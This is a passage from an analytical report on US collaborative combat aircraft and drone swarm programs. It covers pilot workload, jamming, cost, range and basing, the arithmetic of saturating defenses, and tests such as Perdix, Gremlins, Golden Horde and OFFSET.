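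A Vengeance then fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the target was digital. Because no real aircraft could evade the missile or be hit by it, the test measured the Vengeance's ability to launch the missile and gives little evidence of how well a CCA would fight.

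Two days later, Trevithick and Altman reported that two Vengeances and two Furies had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. They were to join older and newer crewed fighters there in a mock offensive against enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, operations director of the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that this would be the first live run through every step of an attack. He called the exercise small and said it would be valuable partly for building trust.

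The division of labor so far is close to the one the planners described in 2014. The software keeps formation and carries out maneuvers, while the pilot assigns tasks and picks targets. One of Bartlett's questions for the exercise was whether the button he pushes "to say 'target'" works properly. If a person selects every target, a CCA is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

### Can a fighter pilot manage the extra work?

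A Reaper crew sits on the ground and has little to do besides operate its aircraft, but an F-22 pilot directing drones must also fly, watch for missiles and fight. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load, and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, adds that it is unclear how many CCAs the Air Force expects one person to manage. Proposals have ranged from three to eight. The planners of 2014 had three in mind if they counted the leader in their formations of four.

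Cropsey's answer is a better interface. He compared the problem to a mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works for routine tasks, such as telling a drone where to fly, but less well for weapons. A pilot who must answer for an attack may need to know why the software classified a radar track as hostile, and a simple display leaves out most of that. Letting the software make more decisions would also reduce the pilot's workload, but the pilot would then exercise less of the judgment that the directive requires.

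Practice may also help. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary when the program began, argues that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and CCAs, as Stassis reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). Simulators let pilots learn at little expense how many drones they can handle. But a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of, so pilots could come to trust the software more than they should.

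A busy pilot could also pass the drones to someone else. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of CCAs in flight, according to Trevithick and Altman. This seems promising, provided the links work when the pilot needs help.

### Jammed links

A wingman's control link is harder to jam than a Reaper's because its controller is nearby. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from 20 miles away arrives a hundred times stronger than one from 200 miles away, so an enemy needs much more power to drown it out. A narrow beam between two aircraft is also harder to detect than a broadcast in all directions.

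The links can still expose the leader. A stealth fighter survives partly by limiting its transmissions, and each order it sends gives the enemy a chance to find it. The pilot therefore has a reason to send few orders and give the drones more freedom. A drone that flies ahead to find air defenses also moves away from its leader and toward the jammers, so its link is weakest in the most dangerous part of the mission. Emerald Flag, which usually concentrates on networks and command links, should show more about these problems than formation flights over Nevada could.

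### Cost and schedule

The Air Force originally planned for 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 500 advanced fighters. Kendall said each would cost roughly one-third as much as a crewed fighter, so 1,000 would cost about as much as 333 more fighters. If the price rose to half that of a fighter, the Air Force could double its advanced fighter force for the same money, though it would also have to find and train the pilots.

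The Air Force also argues that CCAs would save money because crews would train mostly in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less than fighters do and need less maintenance. But development is expensive. The budget plan reproduced by the Congressional Research Service provides about $8.9 billion for developing CCAs from fiscal year 2025 to 2029. In 2026 the Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion for the program, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*.

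The second batch, Increment 2, could raise or lower the average price. In early 2025 the Congressional Research Service expected it might be more complicated and use stealth technology, but later discussion has included simpler and cheaper aircraft. The Air Force planned to work on it with more than 20 companies, and those that lost the first competition can try again. Rogoway reported in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (2026) that the company's candidate, Talon Blue, had flown by early October 2026.

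The current goal is at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than in other recent plans. To reach it by the end of that year, the Air Force would need an average of about 77 aircraft a year from the signing of the production contracts, and more in the later years because production starts slowly.

The Pentagon's record gives reason for doubt. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, does not assess CCA individually, but it found that major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability and that their schedules are too optimistic. CCA went from initial contracts to production in under two and a half years, which is very fast by comparison. GAO also found that programs get into trouble when they begin with immature technology, and it recommended developing such technology separately. The Air Force is partly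 doing this by buying the autonomy software separately from the aircraft. The most likely delay is therefore that the aircraft arrive on time but their software is not yet good enough for pilots to be willing to fight beside them.

### Range and basing

The flight to Florida covered about 1,785 miles, and neither aircraft can currently refuel in the air. Their range is therefore at least that far, and possibly farther, since they may have landed with fuel to spare. Guam, an island with a major American air base, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. A drone with a range of 1,785 miles could fly from Guam to Taiwan but not back. Crewed fighters can make the round trip by refueling from tankers, so a wingman with that range could not accompany its leader the whole way.

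The Air Force's answer is to spread its aircraft over many small bases, some closer to the fighting. Fighters and drones could then take off separately and meet in the air. In April 2026 the unit preparing CCAs for service flew several sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California to test how to keep one supplied and working in contested conditions, Shephard Media reported. But bases closer to the enemy are within reach of more of its missiles, and each base needs fuel, weapons and people. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how the Air Force would store and transport hundreds of large drones. Drones' access to American civil airspace is also still restricted, as it was in 2014. The Air Force would have needed special clearances for the trip to Florida, and Trevithick and Altman think crewed planes surely escorted the drones.

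## Swarming: groups of aircraft that coordinate with each other

The aircraft in a swarm divide tasks among themselves, while a loyal wingman takes each task from a pilot in a nearby cockpit. The U.S. Air Force expected most swarms to consist of small drones, though one passage of the RPA Vector describes larger remotely piloted aircraft swarming "at the command of a single pilot".

### How the swarm would work

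In the planners' fullest description of a swarm, people program a route before takeoff. The aircraft follow it semi-autonomously to an area of interest and avoid each other on the way. An ad hoc wireless network connects them to each other and to a "swarm commander". In such a network, aircraft can relay messages, so a distant one can reach the commander through its neighbors.

Along the way, the aircraft look for threats and targets with their sensors and image-recognition software. Troops on the ground can also request pictures, and the network assigns the best-placed aircraft to each request. The commander can watch the whole swarm or any one aircraft.

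The planners did not explain how the network would choose which drone to send. Sending the nearest drone to each request in turn can cause needless delays. Suppose one soldier wants a picture of a bridge and another wants one of a road. Drone A is two minutes from the bridge and three from the road, while drone B is three minutes from the bridge and ten from the road. If A goes to the bridge because it is nearer, the second soldier waits ten minutes for B. If the drones compare their positions first, A goes to the road, B goes to the bridge, and both soldiers have their pictures in three minutes.

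The definition of swarming varies within the document. One passage has "a single operator" monitoring the group, and another allows "single or multiple operators". The difference affects staffing costs, since a swarm that needs an operator for every two drones saves few people. The planners admitted that supervising several small drones at once was difficult in either case, partly because someone has to fit them into airspace full of other aircraft.

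The planners described a later stage, within 15 to 20 years, in which small drones would form their own networks, governed by rules and roles. They gave no examples, but a rule might be that the nearest jammer turns toward any radar that switches on. A role might be scout or radio relay, which another drone would take over if the first one crashed. These swarms could combine their antennas into one large virtual antenna, or overwhelm an enemy's defenses. They are far more ambitious than the near-term swarm, which would mostly take photographs on request.

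All these versions require that the aircraft exchange information and adjust to each other, and that people supervise them as a group. A light show with a thousand drones that each follow a stored path does not count as a swarm.

### Small drones launched from larger aircraft

The planners wanted Group 2 drones to strike within 10 kilometers of the troops using them. Because small drones such as the Raven have limited range and endurance, the planners proposed launching small drones from manned aircraft or larger remotely piloted ones. The crew of the launching aircraft could control the drones or hand control to troops on the ground, who would then have less equipment to carry.

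The main task of swarming drones would be sensing. An air-launched drone can fly below clouds that block the larger aircraft's cameras, and several drones can follow suspects who split up. Other drones would jam radars, act as decoys or attack. An attack drone can circle, break off its attack if a civilian appears and try again later, which an ordinary bomb cannot do. RPA Vector reported in 2014 that Predators and Reapers had already launched small lethal drones, which crews then guided to their targets over long-distance links.

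Coordination between such drones was less advanced. In a project called Foxhunt, the Air Force Research Laboratory developed algorithms for teams of small drones working with an airborne "mother ship". The drones would seek out targets, predict where a target was heading, move teammates into position and hand tasks to each other, so that sensor operators on the mother ship would see the same target from several angles. Foxhunt was the research project closest to the planners' idea of a swarm. The laboratory made some progress but discontinued it in 2013, before RPA Vector came out, to pursue other objectives.

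### The saturation argument

The military case for swarms rests largely on cost. The planners argued that large numbers of small drones could saturate an enemy's defenses and use up much of its ammunition. Manned aircraft could then follow at less risk.

Suppose a defender has 40 interceptor missiles, fires one at each drone and hits 90 percent of the time. If 30 drones attack, the defender destroys 27 and three get through. If 100 attack, the defender destroys 36 with its 40 missiles and 64 get through. In general:

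drones getting through = drones sent − (hit rate × shots fired)

The defender fires one shot per drone until the missiles run out. Each of the first 40 drones adds an average of 0.1 to the number that get through, while each drone after that adds one. The contrast is even sharper if the defender can see which shots missed. Against 30 drones, it has ten missiles left to fire again at the three survivors, and on average only 0.3 drones get through. Against 100, it has no missiles left for second shots.

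If a drone cost $50,000 and an interceptor $1 million (both invented prices), the attacker would spend $5 million and the defender $40 million. The attacker also benefits if the defender holds its fire to save missiles, because even more drones get through.

### What coordination adds

A hundred drones with clocks and stored routes would exhaust the 40 missiles just as well without communicating. Coordination is useful after the missiles are gone.

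Suppose an attacker sends 56 drones against 20 targets, and 20 of the drones get through. One drone is enough to destroy a target. If each survivor picks a target at random, some will pick the same one, and they will destroy about 13 on average. Dividing the targets among the drones before launch raises this only to about 14, because nobody knows in advance which drones the defender will hit. If the survivors can tell each other which targets they are taking, they can destroy all 20.

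With 100 drones, however, the 64 survivors destroy about 19 of the 20 targets even if they choose at random. Coordination therefore adds about seven targets in the smaller attack and less than one in the larger. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones has little reason to pay for it, at least against fixed targets at known positions. Coordination is worth more against mobile missile launchers, because a drone that finds one can call others.

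Some tasks require coordination. If jamming signals from ten drones reach a radar exactly in step, their combined power is 100 times that of one drone's signal, compared with about ten times if they are out of step. But to keep signals with a three-centimeter wavelength in step, the drones must know their relative positions to within a few millimeters, which is hard for small aircraft in wind.

Coordination also has drawbacks. Radios use power, add weight and help the enemy find the drones. Jamming can break the network, although the short distances between neighbors make this harder, as they do for a loyal wingman's link. If the network fails, the drones can still follow their stored routes, but they no longer coordinate. A software error is more dangerous, because every drone may make the same mistake at once.

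### Small payloads and cheaper defenses

The saturation argument holds only if drones cheap enough to lose can reach the target and are worth shooting at. A drone that weighs less than a pound cannot carry much explosive. It might damage a radar antenna but would do little to a concrete shelter. A defender who can tell that a drone is harmless will save its missiles, so an attacker must mix in some dangerous drones or make the decoys convincing. Adding range and a useful warhead raises the price, until the drone costs about as much as a small cruise missile.

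Slow drones also give defenders time. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones and more than 100 missiles at Israel, and the Israeli military said that no drone reached Israeli territory. The drones took hours to arrive, so fighter jets from several countries could shoot many of them down on the way. Iran sent many aircraft, but too few at any one place and time to exhaust such a defense.

Cheaper defenses weaken the argument further. If the defender in the example had 120 interceptors that cost no more than the drones, only ten of the 100 drones would get through, and the attacker would lose its cost advantage. In 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, but only about 1,300 one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*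 (2026).

Lasers and microwave weapons can defend against swarms without using up missiles. *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves* (Brest, 2026) reported two agreements for directed-energy weapons that could attack swarms. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Pentagon named the four in October. But a laser can still be saturated. If it needs five seconds per drone and each drone is within range for two minutes, it can stop at most 24 that arrive together. Against such a laser, the attacker gains more from precise timing, which clocks can provide, than from numbers alone. A microwave beam may disable several drones at once, which is a reason to spread a swarm out.

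### Perdix, Gremlins and Golden Horde

The best-known American swarm test took place in October 2016 at China Lake, California, where three Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the ten-ounce drone in 2011, and the university's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013, according to AIN's *Pentagon Demonstrates Swarming Micro Drones* (2017). The Department of Defense said the drones made decisions collectively. They also changed formation as needed and showed "self-healing", the ability of a swarm to adapt when it loses members.

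Naval Today's *US Navy F/A-18s release drone swarms in technology demonstration* quotes William Roper, whose office ran the test, as saying that Perdix drones were not "pre-programmed synchronized individuals" but shared "one distributed brain". By his account, Perdix clearly meets the requirement for coordination. It also went beyond the planners' near-term swarm by relying less on a stored route. But no enemy tried to jam or shoot the drones during the test, and flying together is easier than finding targets and dividing them up. Direct communication between every pair of 103 drones would require 5,253 links, so a larger swarm would have to limit which drones communicate directly.

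DARPA's Gremlins program worked instead on recovering air-launched drones. Its jet-powered X-61 would launch from a C-130 transport aircraft, fly its mission and then catch a docking device that the C-130 trailed on a cable. A crew could prepare it to fly again within 24 hours. In a series of flights that began on 28 October 2020, three X-61s each flew for more than two hours, but all nine attempts to recover one failed, some by inches, according to DARPA (2020).

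A year later, the C-130 launched two X-61s and recovered one in the air, according to AIN's *Gremlins UAV Demonstrates First Mid-Air Recovery* (2021). The program's goal was to recover four within 30 minutes. An electrical failure destroyed another X-61 during the same tests, leaving only three aircraft, but a spokesperson said these were enough to prove mathematically that the goal was achievable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test*. A calculation is weaker evidence than recovering four aircraft would be, because aircraft waiting to be recovered can get in each other's way.

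DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021) describes successful tests of "autonomous formation flying positions", but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-61s flew singly, so these were probably positions relative to the C-130. Gremlins therefore does not meet the definition of a swarm. It tested the kind of recoverable, air-launched drone that the 2014 planners wanted, and could have supplied aircraft for a swarm.

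The Air Force's own experiment, Golden Horde, networked weapons instead of aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory fitted small glide bombs with radios and software that let them share information and choose among preapproved "plays", or group tactics. In December 2020 an F-16 dropped two of the bombs. They communicated and picked the two highest-priority targets, but a software loading error kept the new instructions from reaching their navigation systems, so the bombs hit a preset fallback location. After a test with four bombs in February 2021, two F-16s dropped six in May. A ground station sent the bombs a new target in flight. Four reached separate targets at the same time, and the other two struck a single target together.

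Golden Horde comes close to the rule-governed networks in the planners' later stage, since the bombs decided among themselves within limits people had set. It fits the rest of the definition poorly, because a glide bomb cannot circle or take requests from troops, and the commander has only a few minutes to supervise it. Six bombs are also too few to saturate a serious defense.

### Supervising a large swarm

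One person can handle only a few aircraft that each need regular attention, according to the fan-out formula. A swarm avoids this limit only if the person gives orders to groups and the software works out what each aircraft should do.

DARPA tested this in its OFFSET program, in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns. The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Julie Adams and colleagues measured the commander's mental workload in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and assigned tactics, such as surrounding a building, to groups of robots. An algorithm estimated workload from heart rate and other signals recorded by sensors on the commander's body. One person could supervise more than 100 robots. The estimates often crossed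 the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

This is good evidence that one person can direct a large group through a planned mission, but weaker evidence that one person could do so in combat. A few minutes of overload may do no harm in an exercise, but overload is likely to come when several things go wrong at once, which is when an enemy would attack. The commander also did not have to approve real strikes. If a person must judge each target separately, a queue will form whenever targets arrive faster than the person can assess them, however well the swarm flies itself.

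### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. It missed its August 2025 deadline, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Through Replicator, the Pentagon mainly sought to buy systems in large numbers. In November 2024 it also hired three companies to develop software that would let the systems work together, which they need before they can operate as a swarm.

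The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Defense One calls essentially a rebranding of Replicator, has put more emphasis on coordination. On 13 January 2026, the group, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. The aim is an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a whole fleet of drones from different makers, on land, at sea and in the air. Companies go through a series of increasingly difficult trials and drop out if they fail one, according to DIU (2026).

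Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the person must always understand what the system is doing and why. These aims may conflict. "Keep the road clear until noon" is quick to say, but the software has to determine what counts as clear and what force it may use. The commander may discover a misunderstanding only after the drones have acted on it.

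The latest American swarm program as of late November 2026 was the Orchestrator, which would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program but would publish the results only when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The program clearly covers supervision of a group, but it is less clear whether the vehicles would coordinate directly with each other or only through central software. If they relied on central software, an enemy who jammed the link to it could reduce the swarm to separate drones.

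Meanwhile, the largest purchases are still aimed at quantity. Under its Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Ukraine's experience supports buying in bulk, since its forces use more than a million drones a year and mostly fly them one at a time. But each of those drones needs its own crew, and Defense One notes that American commanders cannot spare the troops to operate drones this way.

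The Air Force no longer directs much of this work. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a drone office that took authority from the military services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.
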